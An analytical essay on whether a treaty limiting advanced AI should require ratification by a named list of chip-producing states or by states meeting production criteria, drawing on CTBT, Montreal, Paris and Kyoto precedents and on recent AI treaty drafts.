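# Required Chip-Producing States in an AI Treaty: A Named List or Production Criteria

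## Entry into force and the states that make advanced chips

An entry-into-force condition is the event, or the set of ratifications, that must occur before a treaty binds its parties. Usually the treaty takes effect once a set number of states have ratified it. Some treaties also require particular states to ratify, because the rules would achieve little without them. A treaty to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is an obvious candidate for such a requirement. Developers train the most capable AI systems on thousands of specialised chips, and only a few economies make those chips, the machines that produce them, or the memory they use.

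A drafter who wants those economies in the treaty from the first day can use either a named list or a production criterion. A named list names the required states, which are the states that must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force. A production criterion uses measured production or production capability to identify the required states or to set the total participation the treaty needs.

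### From adoption to entry into force

Negotiators finish by adopting a text, which fixes the wording but does not oblige any state to follow it. Governments then sign. Where the treaty requires ratification, a signatory does not yet have to carry out the treaty's terms, but it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, which sets out the general rules for making and ending treaties. A state accepts the treaty as binding by ratifying it, often after a vote in the national legislature. Ratification takes effect internationally when the government hands a document, the instrument of ratification, to the treaty's depositary. A state that never signed can usually accept the treaty as binding in one step, called accession.

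The depositary is the government or official that receives states' instruments of ratification and announces when states have met the conditions for entry into force. For many multilateral treaties it is the Secretary-General of the United Nations. The work is mostly clerical, and the Vienna Convention requires the depositary to do it impartially. A depositary can easily count forty instruments or check ratifications against a list of names. Calculating the ratifying states' share of world chip production is poorly suited to the role because it requires information that the instruments don't contain.

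Months or years may pass between a state's ratification and the treaty's entry into force. Until then, the state has committed itself but does not yet bear the treaty's main obligations. This makes a demanding condition for entry into force more attractive, because a government that fears restraining its own industry while a rival carries on can ratify early, knowing that the limits will not apply until the rival has ratified too.

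Some treaties do not say when they enter into force. Under the Vienna Convention, such a treaty enters into force once all the negotiating states have consented to be bound by it, unless they agree otherwise. Any of those states can therefore block the treaty, whether or not its industry makes anything the treaty regulates.

### Making one AI chip

The case for singling out chip producers is that few places can carry out each step of making advanced chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the supply chain as narrow and specialised enough to monitor. The paper is a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of AI.

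Chip production begins with design, in which engineers lay out a processor's billions of transistors and send the finished layout to a manufacturer. NVIDIA, an American company, designs the vast majority of AI chips. Other designers include AMD and Google in the United States and Huawei in China.

The manufacturer then needs a machine that can print the layout. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. ASML depends on Zeiss in Germany for the mirrors and on its own subsidiary in California for the light sources.

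Factories called fabs make chips on silicon wafers. Over several months, machines deposit, print and etch one layer on top of another until each wafer carries dozens of processors. TSMC, whose main fabs are in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips (the processors themselves) for AI hardware. In 2025 most of them came from versions of its 5 nm process node. A process node's name refers to a generation of chip manufacturing, no longer to a physical dimension. Scher and colleagues thought it likely that only two or three plants supported the 5 nm node. TSMC now also makes chips in Arizona, and Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States run fabs with EUV machines.

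High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor so that it does not have to wait for data. Two or three companies dominate the market. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, and Micron is American, with memory fabs in Japan and Taiwan. Packaging, the last specialised step before testing and server assembly, joins the processor and the memory stacks on a common base to form one component. TSMC does much of this packaging, mainly in Taiwan.

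Making one chip can involve the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan before it reaches a data centre. China, a leading developer of AI, is also a second, smaller source of supply. Its emerging domestic supply chain already produces some notable AI chips, according to Scher and colleagues.

### A gap in the rules or a veto

If a treaty enters into force without the state whose fabs make most AI processors, its inspectors have no right to enter those fabs, and nothing in the treaty stops the fabs' owner from selling to buyers in other states outside it. The parties may declare every chip they own while an undeclared stock builds up elsewhere.

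*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) is about how such agreements should end. Finke's representative case is a state outside the agreement that used to lag far behind but has acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and begun to build the facilities. The quickest frontier data centre so far took about four months to complete. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, so that the parties have time to stay ahead.

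Finke's paper also shows how easily a plausible membership could include the leading AI developers but miss the main chip producers. He assumes that the NATO states and China sign, and that the states left outside have much less ability to develop frontier AI. He expects wider membership in practice and chose this as a pessimistic case. NATO plus China includes American chip design and Dutch lithography, but it leaves out Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and with them most of the advanced wafer fabrication, HBM and packaging.

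Making the producer a required state closes that gap but also makes it a blocking state, one whose refusal alone keeps the treaty from entering into force. It may refuse outright or demand something in return for ratifying, and a power that opposes the treaty can stop it by winning over just one such state. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, is still not in force because some of its 44 required states have not ratified it.

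Delay would probably harm an AI treaty more than it would most treaties. Scher and colleagues report that the computation needed to train an AI system to a given level of capability has historically fallen to a third each year. To keep the same control over capabilities, inspectors would have to monitor smaller clusters of chips each year, with the minimum size falling at the same rate. If the trend held and one reluctant legislature took two years to ratify, that minimum would be a ninth of its original size by the time the treaty began.

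A treaty could also do without some steps of the supply chain for longer than others. If the states with the main fabs stay out, the problem arrives within months, because their chips can go straight into data centres. If the Netherlands stays out, the danger builds more slowly, because a buyer of its EUV machines still has to build and staff a fab. That danger may also last longer. Scher and colleagues point out that AI chips are useful for only a few years, whereas manufacturing capacity can produce chips for many. If the Netherlands joins, the parties gain some leverage over a state that hosts fabs and stays out, because they could deny it new EUV machines, although its existing machines would keep producing chips. A drafter could therefore reasonably require one of these states to join and only encourage another.

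### What the AI treaty drafts provide

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) has the fullest entry-into-force article of the AI drafts discussed here. The treaty bans AI systems trained with more computation than a set threshold, initially 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). It is open for signature by all states and takes effect 60 days after the second state deposits its instrument of ratification with the UN Secretary-General. For each later state, it takes effect on the 30th day after that state's deposit.

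Any two states could bring the treaty into force, even if neither had fabs or AI companies, and its ban would then bind only them. An early start would still have some value. The parties would have to hold a conference within a year to review the threshold, and to negotiate in good faith towards an enforcement agency, so larger states might later find a working institution to join. But Miotti gives no reason for the number two, and the treaty's main duty on hardware is to report large concentrations of chips, which does not cover the fabs that make them.

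The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, has a slightly more selective condition for entry into force. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies it as the only binding international treaty on AI. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). This requires some of the organisation's members to take part without making any one of them indispensable. The convention can work without the chip producers because it sets out human-rights principles and does not limit frontier models.

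The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues depends on the states that make advanced chips. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires monitoring of every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips. Article VI extends this monitoring to chip production. A new Coalition Technical Body coordinates the tracking of AI chips from the manufacture of the processor and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), through testing, packaging and assembly, until each chip is in a declared facility. If tracking is not feasible at a plant, or not yet in place, the plant must stop making AI chips.

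Article VI also lets parties sell AI chips to one another with a presumption of approval. Each transfer of manufacturing equipment between parties needs the consensus of the Executive Council, because a state might join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. Sales of chips or equipment to non-parties carry a presumption of denial. The council may also limit the total number of AI chips made each year, so that no party can stockpile them for a later breakout.

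The treaty's controls work only where a party has jurisdiction. The Technical Body cannot halt a production line in a country that has not joined, and an annual limit would have little effect if it did not cover the main producer. The draft contains no entry-into-force condition, ratification clause or depositary, so several of its deadlines run from a date that it never fixes. Parties must register their chip clusters and consolidate them in declared facilities within 120 days of entry into force, and the first review conference follows after three years. The definition of post-training also depends on this date, because it includes further training of any model that existed before entry into force. Post-training is subject to a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP.

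The web version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website. Its Article VI is much the same but has no annual limit on production, and it also lacks a provision on entry into force. MIRI's researchers present both texts as illustrations and leave many details to annexes, so the omission probably reflects an early stage of drafting more than a considered choice. If governments adopted the text as it stands, the Vienna Convention's default would apply, and every negotiating state would have to accept the treaty before it took effect. If only the United States and China had negotiated it, it could take effect without Taiwan, the Netherlands or South Korea.

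Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states, using economic sanctions where inducements fail. Their Article I adds a strong reason to join, since only parties may own AI chips or have the capability to make them. This puts heavy pressure on a hesitant chip producer, but the restriction applies only once the treaty is in force. If entry into force required that producer's ratification, it could block the treaty's penalties by not ratifying. This conflict between requiring certain states to ratify and penalizing outsiders is perhaps the best argument for MIRI's reliance on a small founding coalition.

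Both MIRI texts name states that would help run the treaty, but neither names states that must join before it enters into force. The 2025 paper makes the United States and China the first members of the Executive Council, each with a veto. The web version reserves five of the fifteen council seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Neither group includes Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea or Japan.

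More recent proposals describe the participants in similarly political terms. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, keeps the fifteen-article structure. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on an essay that recommends a deal between "all major world powers", with a verified slowdown agreed by the United States and China. A treaty clause that listed the "major world powers" might well leave out every HBM producer and every maker of EUV machines.

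### The two devices as treaty language

Neither Miotti's text nor MIRI's contains a named list or a production criterion for entry into force, so the wording here is illustrative. A named list needs one sentence and an annex:

> This Treaty shall enter into force 90 days after all the States listed in Annex 1 have deposited their instruments of ratification.

The depositary compares the instruments with the annex, and every state in the annex is a blocking state. A production criterion can take this form:

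> This Treaty shall enter into force 90 days after States that together accounted for at least [X] per cent of world production of leading-edge logic chips in [year] have deposited their instruments of ratification.

No state appears by name, but a large producer can still block entry into force if the others cannot reach the required share without it. Negotiators would have to agree on the percentage, the reference year for production data, the process nodes that count as leading-edge, and whose figures the depositary must accept.

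## A fixed list of required states

A named list is easy to apply because anyone can check the ratifications against the annex, and nobody has to measure a fab's output or agree on whose figures to trust. Its drawback is that every listed state has the same veto, whether it makes most of the world's AI processors or one minor component.

The fullest precedent is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which prohibits all nuclear explosions. Under Article XIV (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 1996), the treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in Annex 2 have deposited their instruments of ratification.

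### The conditions that negotiators rejected

The Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva that decides by consensus, negotiated the treaty from 1994 to 1996. Rebecca Johnson, who reported on the talks as they happened, describes in *Unfinished Business* (2009) how delegations left the entry-into-force condition until late and then nearly lost the treaty over it.

The eight states that mattered most to the test ban were well known. Five were the nuclear-weapon states recognised by the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT): the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The others were India, Israel and Pakistan, which diplomats called the "threshold states" and which had nuclear capabilities but had stayed outside the NPT. Russia, Britain and China insisted that the ban should not take effect until all eight had ratified it. They reasoned that a test ban achieves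 little if the states able to test are free to ignore it, which is similar to the case for requiring chip producers to ratify an AI treaty.

Many other delegations wanted to require a number of ratifications without naming any states. Australia suggested 60 and Japan 30, so that no single government could block the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, already used this approach and required 65. Britain's ambassador, Sir Michael Weston, objected that a number did not guarantee that any of the important countries would join. A Swedish draft tried to meet both concerns by requiring 40 ratifications, including those of the five nuclear-weapon states, but it did not require the threshold states to ratify.

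Britain and France first proposed to require every member of the Conference. Russia preferred to require all 68 states that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) listed as having nuclear reactors or nuclear research programmes. Both lists would include the threshold states without singling them out, though the first would do so only once the Conference had admitted Israel. This fooled few people, and *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a report from the Acronym Institute, the British disarmament group that Johnson co-founded, called the camouflage "pretty thin".

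Several governments tried to keep a list but remove the veto. The United States suggested requiring only 95 per cent of the listed states to ratify, or letting a conference of ratifying states waive the condition after two years, provided that the five nuclear-weapon states had already ratified. Mexico called the waiver plan "multi-hostage taking" because the five would keep their veto. China complained that it discriminated against the five. Iran's draft required 65 of the IAEA's 68 states, but delegates pointed out that the three missing states might all be nuclear-armed. Austria proposed letting the states that had ratified apply the treaty provisionally among themselves. The United States answered that these states would have no legal power to inspect a suspected test site if the suspected state refused.

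In March 1996 Britain suggested a clause requiring ratification by the states on the IAEA list that had no treaty obligation to forgo nuclear weapons. Only eight states met that description. India and Israel objected that the clause singled them out. Japan and South Africa feared that it would legitimise the threshold states as nuclear powers and weaken the NPT. Israel was willing to be listed among more than 40 nuclear-capable states but not among eight, because the short list would expose its policy of neither confirming nor denying that it had nuclear weapons.

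On 28 May the chairman of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, proposed another formula, backed by Britain, that required ratification by the 37 states that were to host a primary seismic station or a radionuclide laboratory in the treaty's monitoring system. Scientists who had designed the network warned against tying it to this dispute. On 26 June India withdrew its stations from the system, and two other countries had meanwhile offered new ones, so the list was changing while delegates argued about it. The formula had given a reluctant state a reason to stop cooperating, and a chip treaty would do the same if it drew its list from the states that volunteered production data or hosted inspectors.

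Ramaker also offered a fallback on 20 June. If the 37 states had not all ratified within five years, 75 ratifications would be enough, unless a ratifying state asked for a conference. The conference could then bring the treaty into force by a two-thirds vote. India, the United States, Israel and Japan showed interest. China, Russia, Pakistan and Britain rejected it immediately.

It is hard to tell how much of this firmness was real. Johnson reports that a former US official remembered a Russian memo proposing that the five nuclear-weapon states conclude the treaty among themselves if the talks had not finished by September. If the official remembered correctly, Moscow did not need the three threshold states as badly as its negotiators claimed. During the G7 summit in late June, British officials telephoned Weston and told him to be more flexible, but by then the text was almost finished.

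### The formula behind Annex 2

Ramaker's text of 28 June replaced the 37 monitoring hosts with 44 states chosen by a formula. An article-by-article analysis hosted by FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, describes the two demands that the formula had to satisfy. Some governments insisted on including all the nuclear-weapon states and all the threshold states. Others refused any list that looked arbitrary or that contained only those eight. Annex 2 therefore applies three tests:

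- The state was a member of the Conference on Disarmament on 18 June 1996.
- It formally participated in the Conference's 1996 session.
- It appears in the IAEA's table of power reactors of April 1996 or its table of research reactors of December 1995.

The membership date was deliberate. The Conference had agreed by consensus on 17 June to admit new members, including Israel, so a date one day later brought in all eight states that Russia, Britain and China wanted. The reactor tables linked the list, indirectly, to nuclear testing. They also reduced the list to fewer than the Conference's 61 members without any negotiator having to exclude a state by name.

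The participation test, which required formal participation in the Conference's 1996 session, excluded Yugoslavia without naming it. The old federation had broken up, and several members did not accept the new Federal Republic of Yugoslavia as its sole successor, so the Conference had kept the federation's seat but left it empty. If Annex 2 had named Yugoslavia, a state that signed the treaty might have appeared to recognise the Federal Republic's claim. Johnson adds that the test also excluded Iraq, because the United States did not want Saddam Hussein to gain leverage by threatening not to ratify.

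Annex 2 gives the formula and then the 44 names. The negotiators applied the formula once, before the treaty opened for signature. Article XIV refers to the states listed, so the depositary never has to consult an IAEA table or decide who took part in a meeting in 1996.

### India's objection

A more neutral formula did not persuade India. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, had said on 20 June that India would accept no wording that affected its sovereign right to decide whether to join. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, India refused mainly because it considered the entry-into-force condition unprecedented and contrary to customary international law, and because the treaty did not commit the nuclear-weapon states to eliminating their weapons by a fixed date.

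Ramaker stated for the record that Article XIV left every state free to decide whether to sign and ratify, and that the conferences it provided for had nothing to do with Security Council sanctions. He was right about the law, but India's complaint was about pressure, and a state will certainly come under pressure if its absence blocks a treaty that nearly every other state wants.

On 8 August Ghose proposed a simple condition of 65 ratifications and warned that India would block consensus if the clause still included India. India did block consensus, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus and adopted it on 10 September 1996. When the treaty opened for signature, India, one of its required states, had already refused to sign.

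Johnson notes that many diplomats thought India had already decided to walk away, whatever Article XIV contained. The list may therefore not have caused India's refusal, but it made that refusal decisive. George Perkovich, an American analyst of South Asia's nuclear politics, had warned in early June that if India was unlikely to join, making the treaty depend on India was "self defeating".

### The nine missing ratifications

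Thirty years later, 35 of the 44 listed states have ratified. According to the CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force, the nine that have not are China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed.

Russia joined the nine missing states only recently. In September 2023, a statement to a conference on the treaty, published by the Arms Control Association (2023), still described Russia as having signed and ratified, and noted that Moscow had repeatedly pointed to America's failure to ratify. Russia has since withdrawn its ratification. Nine listed states were also missing at the end of 2008. One more state has ratified since then, but because of Russia's withdrawal the count has not improved in almost two decades. When a treaty needs every listed state to have ratified at the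 same time, withdrawals can undo progress until the last one ratifies.

Six of the nine belong to the group of eight that the list was meant to capture. The formula added the other three, Egypt, Iran and North Korea, and the treaty could not enter into force without them even if the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel all ratified. North Korea complicates the criticism a little, because it tested a nuclear device in 2006 and any drafter would now want to bind it. A well-informed list of eight would have left it out in 1996, when it was a party to the NPT and negotiators regarded it as already barred from testing, but the broad formula included it.

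If the treaty is still not in force three years after it opened for signature, Article XIV's only remedy is a conference of the states that have ratified. They can meet then, and at later anniversaries, to agree by consensus on lawful measures to speed up ratification. They have met every second year since 1999, usually to issue a declaration urging the others to join. The Acronym Institute reported that in 1997, two years before the first conference, some delegates were already dismissing it as a "handwringing conference".

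The treaty has still had some effect. Nearly every country has signed it, and the signatories have built most of its monitoring network. Twenty of the network's stations detected North Korea's 2006 test. A chip treaty in the same position would probably achieve less, because seismic stations can detect an explosion from another continent, but inspectors need permission to enter a fab and count wafers.

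Annex 2 shows that negotiators can use a criterion to produce a list and make it easier to defend. Israel's preference for being one of 40 states over being one of eight suggests that this has diplomatic value. But the list stays fixed when the facts behind it change. A state that builds its first reactor today does not become a required state, and one that closes its last reactor keeps its veto. Reactors last for decades, so the nuclear list has gone out of date fairly slowly. A list of chip producers could be out of date within a few years if a new fab or a new supplier of HBM changed which states mattered.

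### Two candidate lists of chip states

Drafters of an AI treaty could start with a list of the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. These six cover the main steps from chip design to packaging, as well as China's separate supply chain. Japan has the weakest case for inclusion, which rests on Micron's memory fabs there and on Japanese suppliers of chipmaking materials.

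A longer list would add states that host suppliers of critical inputs. Germany is the obvious candidate, because Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's machines. Singapore is another, with about 10 per cent of chip production according to Fortune (2025), although that figure covers all kinds of chips and is weak evidence of its role in making AI processors.

Neither list comes from an AI treaty draft, and the assessments that follow are inferences from the CTBT.

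#### Hold-outs

If each listed state independently has a 90 per cent chance of ratifying within some period, the chance that all of them ratify is about 53 per cent for six states, 43 per cent for eight and 1 per cent for 44. Real decisions are not independent. Pakistan voted for the CTBT in the General Assembly but would not sign before India, so listing Pakistan added little risk to what India already posed. Even so, each added state can lower the chance that all ratify, so there should be a good reason to list it.

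Germany's case looks weak on this measure. Zeiss's mirrors threaten the treaty only if someone outside it can build them into an EUV machine, and at present only ASML can do that. If the Netherlands has ratified, requiring Germany to ratify too adds a little security but gives Germany a full veto. Singapore's contribution is harder to judge without figures for advanced chips alone. It is probably better to invite both states early than to put them on the list of required states.

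A deeper problem with the short list is that it includes the United States and China, which both signed the CTBT but have not ratified it. Requiring every listed state to ratify before a treaty takes effect is supposed to reassure rivals that none of them will be bound alone. Britain relied on this in 1996, expecting a strict list to reassure Pakistan and isolate India, but Pakistan did not sign. The United States and China have had the same reassurance for 30 years, because the treaty cannot bind either of them without the other, and it has not been enough to get them to ratify. They might want an AI treaty more than they have wanted the test ban, but putting them on a list would not make them want it.

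An AI treaty would need both countries with or without a list, so naming them adds less risk than it seems to. The additional risk comes mainly from the other four. Taiwan is the most difficult of these because China may refuse to appear beside it in a list of states. Annex 2 avoided a similar question of recognition by leaving out Yugoslavia, which hardly weakened the test ban. Leaving out Taiwan would exclude the fabs that make most advanced AI processors, so the drafters would have to find another way to name it.

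#### Bargaining for side payments

A required state can ask for something in return for ratifying, and the last one to ratify can ask for the most, because everyone else has committed and is waiting. The CTBT's best example of a late concession comes from before the treaty was adopted. China objected to the rules for on-site inspections after the text of 28 June was supposedly final. The United States had publicly opposed reopening the text, but it agreed that an inspection would need at least 30 votes in the treaty's 51-member Executive Council. The change may have secured China's signature, but it infuriated India, which had been told that negotiations were closed when it made its own proposals.

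Once a text is final, any inducements for a hold-out must come from outside the treaty, such as market access, aid or security guarantees. Small states with little at stake can have a reason to ask for them. Bangladesh, which had no ambition to build nuclear weapons, told the Conference that as one of the world's poorest countries it would base its decision on "budgetary arithmetic", though it has since ratified.

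On the short list, the Netherlands and South Korea have the strongest case for compensation. The treaty could reduce Dutch sales of EUV machines and South Korean sales of HBM, though neither country would lead the AI race that the treaty is meant to restrain. Taiwan has a similar economic claim and would probably also want security assurances, which the United States might find difficult to give and China would certainly oppose. A longer list would let Germany and Singapore demand compensation too, while adding less control over chip production.

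The Chemical Weapons Convention put pressure on states that had not ratified it. It needed 65 ratifications from any states, so it was going to take effect with or without the United States. The Clinton administration told the Senate that America would miss important posts and decisions if it stayed out, and won ratification in April 1997. A required state never faces that argument before entry into force, because the treaty cannot take effect without it. For this reason, Johnson thinks flexible conditions may speed up ratification more than rigid ones do.

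Chip producers are a harder case than her comparison suggests. The convention could start work with 65 parties and press the rest to follow. But an AI treaty that started without Taiwan or South Korea might lose control of the hardware while waiting for them to join.

#### Offence at inclusion or omission

India objected to being listed because the list was a means of constraining it. Some governments worried instead that listing India, Israel and Pakistan beside the five nuclear-weapon states would flatter them. A list of chip producers would carry less stigma, as most governments are proud of their fabs. The Netherlands might still dislike being named in an annex because of one company, and no state on a list of six would have the cover that Israel had on a list of 44.

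Leaving a state off the list is more likely to cause offense in a chip treaty than it was in a treaty on nuclear tests. A government that has spent heavily on fabs may take the omission as a slight to its industry, or as exclusion from the body that will set the rules. If drafters try to satisfy everyone, the list will be long and many states will be able to stop the treaty from taking effect. Drafters could instead offer these states seats on a governing council, which would give them status without that veto.

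A formula in the style of Annex 2 would make either list look less like a selection by the great powers, but its criteria would have to be chosen carefully. For example, a test based on fabs with EUV machines would include Ireland, where Intel runs such a fab, but exclude China, which has been unable to buy the machines.

### Pax Silica as a current example

Governments have recently begun to choose partners in the chip supply chain by name. Pax Silica is a US-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to semiconductors. Seven countries signed its declaration at the launch in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF, counts 25 signatories by August 2026. In October the State Department welcomed Paraguay as the 26th, according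 to *Gobierno firma con EE.UU. ceder energía y tierras raras para centros IA* (2026) in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color.

Semafor's *Qatar and UAE join Trump administration's Pax Silica agreement* (2026) reports that Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, the official in charge of Pax Silica, has called it a "coalition of capabilities" whose membership follows each country's industrial strengths. States join by invitation and signature, however, not by meeting a published production criterion. Paraguay contributes critical minerals and hydroelectric power, and once "critical inputs" include such contributions, a longer list of chip states has no obvious end.

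The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists the consortium's members in late June as Argentina, Australia, Britain, Costa Rica, Finland, Germany, Greece, India, Israel, Japan, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and the European Union. Later signatories include Italy and Paraguay. Four of the six states on the short chip list are members, as are both states added on the longer list, but China and Taiwan are not.

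China's absence is unsurprising, since the group aims partly to reduce dependence on it. Taiwan was a "guest contributor" at the launch, and reporters asked Helberg why the leading supplier of AI chips was not a full member, according to Chen, Wu and Gorin in *US Says Pax Silica May Add New Partners in Early 2026*. Helberg denied that Washington had sidelined Taiwan and told a briefing that it "was at the table", the Taipei Times (2025) reported. In January 2026 representatives of Taiwan and the United States signed a separate joint statement endorsing the declaration's principles, according to the Taipei Times (2026). At the June summit Taiwan was still a "non-signatory participant", according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). The United States has thus secured Taiwan's cooperation without listing it as a signatory, though only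 for a non-binding declaration.

The Netherlands attended the first meeting in December 2025 but signed only in June 2026, in the same week as Germany and the EU. The declaration did not depend on any particular signature, so the Dutch absence delayed nothing. The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026) reports that a minister from the United Arab Emirates cited two benefits of joining: faster approval of investments in the United States and access to technology that many countries lack. The Emirates obtained these benefits without a veto, so a required state that had one could reasonably expect more.

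Pax Silica is therefore an example of selecting states by name, but not of making an agreement depend on them. Its membership would also be a poor starting point for an AI treaty's annex, because it lacks China and Taiwan and the group exists to expand the industry. Helberg has argued that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

Even the signatories' willingness has varied with what they were asked to sign. On 15 November 2026 the group issued the San Francisco Declaration, which sets out what its participants should protect and proposes five working groups. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists ten signatories: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Only three, the United States, Japan and South Korea, are on the short list of chip states.

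## Share thresholds and capability tests

A treaty can also identify chip producers by what they make instead of by name. Such a production criterion takes one of three forms. A coverage threshold requires the ratifying states to hold a set share of world production between them. An individual-share test requires every state above a set share to ratify. A capability test requires ratification by every state that hosts a defined kind of facility, whatever its share of world output.

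The sample clauses are again illustrative, and negotiators would have to settle the values in square brackets. A coverage threshold could read:

> This Treaty shall enter into force 90 days after at least [20] States, which together accounted for at least [two-thirds] of world production of logic chips at the [5 nm] process node or newer in [year], have deposited their instruments of ratification.

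An individual-share test drops the combined total:

> This Treaty shall enter into force 90 days after every State that accounted for more than [one-third] of world production of logic chips at the [5 nm] process node or newer in [year] has deposited its instrument of ratification.

A capability test drops the percentages altogether:

> This Treaty shall enter into force 90 days after instruments of ratification have been deposited by every State that, on [date], hosted a fab able to start at least [5,000] wafers per month at the [5 nm] process node or newer.

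The capability test includes a minimum so that a state does not become required just because it hosts a small research line. To apply a coverage threshold, the depositary needs the ratifying states' output and a world total. An individual-share test also needs figures for states that have not ratified, which those states may not want to supply. A capability test needs only a yes or no for each state, though someone still has to establish what each fab can do.

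### Who can block a coverage threshold

The ratifying states meet a threshold T when their shares add up to at least T. If a state with share s stays out, the others can reach at most 1 − s, so that state alone can stop them from meeting the threshold when s is greater than 1 − T. The same rule applies to a group of states if s is their combined share.

With a threshold of T, up to 1 − T of production can stay outside without stopping the treaty. This is one-third at a threshold of two-thirds and a tenth at 90 per cent.

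Suppose that four states make all the world's advanced chips, with State A making 55 per cent, B 25, C 12 and D 8.

| Threshold | Share that can stay out | States that block alone | Smallest groups that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | A | A |
| Two-thirds | 33.3% | A | A and B, or A and C |
| 90% | 10% | A, B and C | A, B and C |
| 95% | 5% | A, B, C and D | A, B, C and D |

With a two-thirds threshold, only A can block the treaty alone, but B and C can block it together because they hold 37 per cent. B and D hold 33 per cent and cannot block it, since A and C reach 67 per cent without them. If a data revision moved one percentage point from C to D, A and C would have only 66 per cent, and B and D could block the treaty. Governments would have a strong reason to dispute small corrections whenever shares fall this close to the threshold.

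At 90 per cent, A, B and C each have a veto, so the clause has the same effect as a named list of those three. D's ratification makes no difference at either level. A threshold of 95 per cent would require D's ratification too, but it would add a fourth veto to cover the last 8 per cent of production.

Lowering the threshold does little to weaken a dominant producer's veto. A can block the treaty at any threshold above 45 per cent, so the drafters could remove its veto only by accepting a treaty that might take effect with less than half of production covered. Because Taiwan dominates production of the most advanced logic chips, almost any useful threshold for those chips alone would require its participation.

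By contrast, under an individual-share test set at one-third, only A exceeds the threshold, so its ratification brings the treaty into force with 55 per cent of production covered, even if B, C and D all stay out. A is also the only state that can block the two-thirds coverage threshold alone, but meeting that threshold requires at least another 11.7 percentage points from other states. In general, a coverage threshold of T cannot be met while any state with a share above 1 − T is missing, so it includes an individual-share test at that level and also sets a minimum for total production covered.

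In return, the individual-share test prevents coalitions, such as B and C, from holding up the treaty. It also lets drafters tell each government in advance whether it has a veto. But if production spread out until no state had more than a third, the clause would not require any particular state to ratify, so it needs a minimum number of ratifications as a backstop.

### Montreal and Paris

Environmental treaties have mostly used the coverage threshold, usually alongside a minimum number of ratifications. To start on 1 January 1989 as planned, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, needed ratification by at least 11 states or regional organisations that together represented at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of these chemicals in 1986. Enough of them ratified in time for the protocol to start on that date.

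The Montreal Protocol measured states' shares by consumption, and the choice of measure affects which states can block a treaty. The protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports (FCDO 1990). Under that definition, a state that made 55 per cent of the world's chips, exported nine-tenths of them and imported none would have only 5.5 per cent of world consumption. The measure suited Montreal because the protocol's first control froze each party's consumption at the 1986 level. A chip treaty that copied it would give the veto to the states whose data centres install chips instead of the states that make them. Production is the better measure if the treaty's controls fall on fabs.

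The Paris Agreement of 2015 could take effect only after at least 55 parties to the UN climate convention, together accounting for at least an estimated 55 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions, had joined. No state could block it alone, because states with up to 45 per cent of emissions could stay out and even China, the largest emitter, had only about a fifth. The agreement took effect in November 2016, less than a year after its adoption. This is weak evidence that a chip treaty would take effect as quickly, because the parties to Paris set their own emission targets and gave up little by ratifying early.

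### Russia's veto over the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 resembles a chip treaty more closely because it set binding limits for a group of industrialised states. To take effect, it needed 55 ratifications, including from industrialised states that together produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Developing countries counted towards the 55 ratifications but not towards the percentage, so even China could not block the treaty.

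The negotiators fixed the emissions shares in advance. A table in the UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Kyoto Protocol* (1997) gives the United States 36.1 per cent, Russia 17.4, Japan 8.5 and Germany 7.4. It covers only the 34 states that had reported their emissions by the day of adoption. Ukraine had a limit under the protocol but no entry in the table, so its ratification could count toward the required number of states but not toward the required percentage. If a chip treaty treated missing data in this way, a producer that withheld its data could not block the treaty from entering into force, but the treaty might also take effect without that producer.

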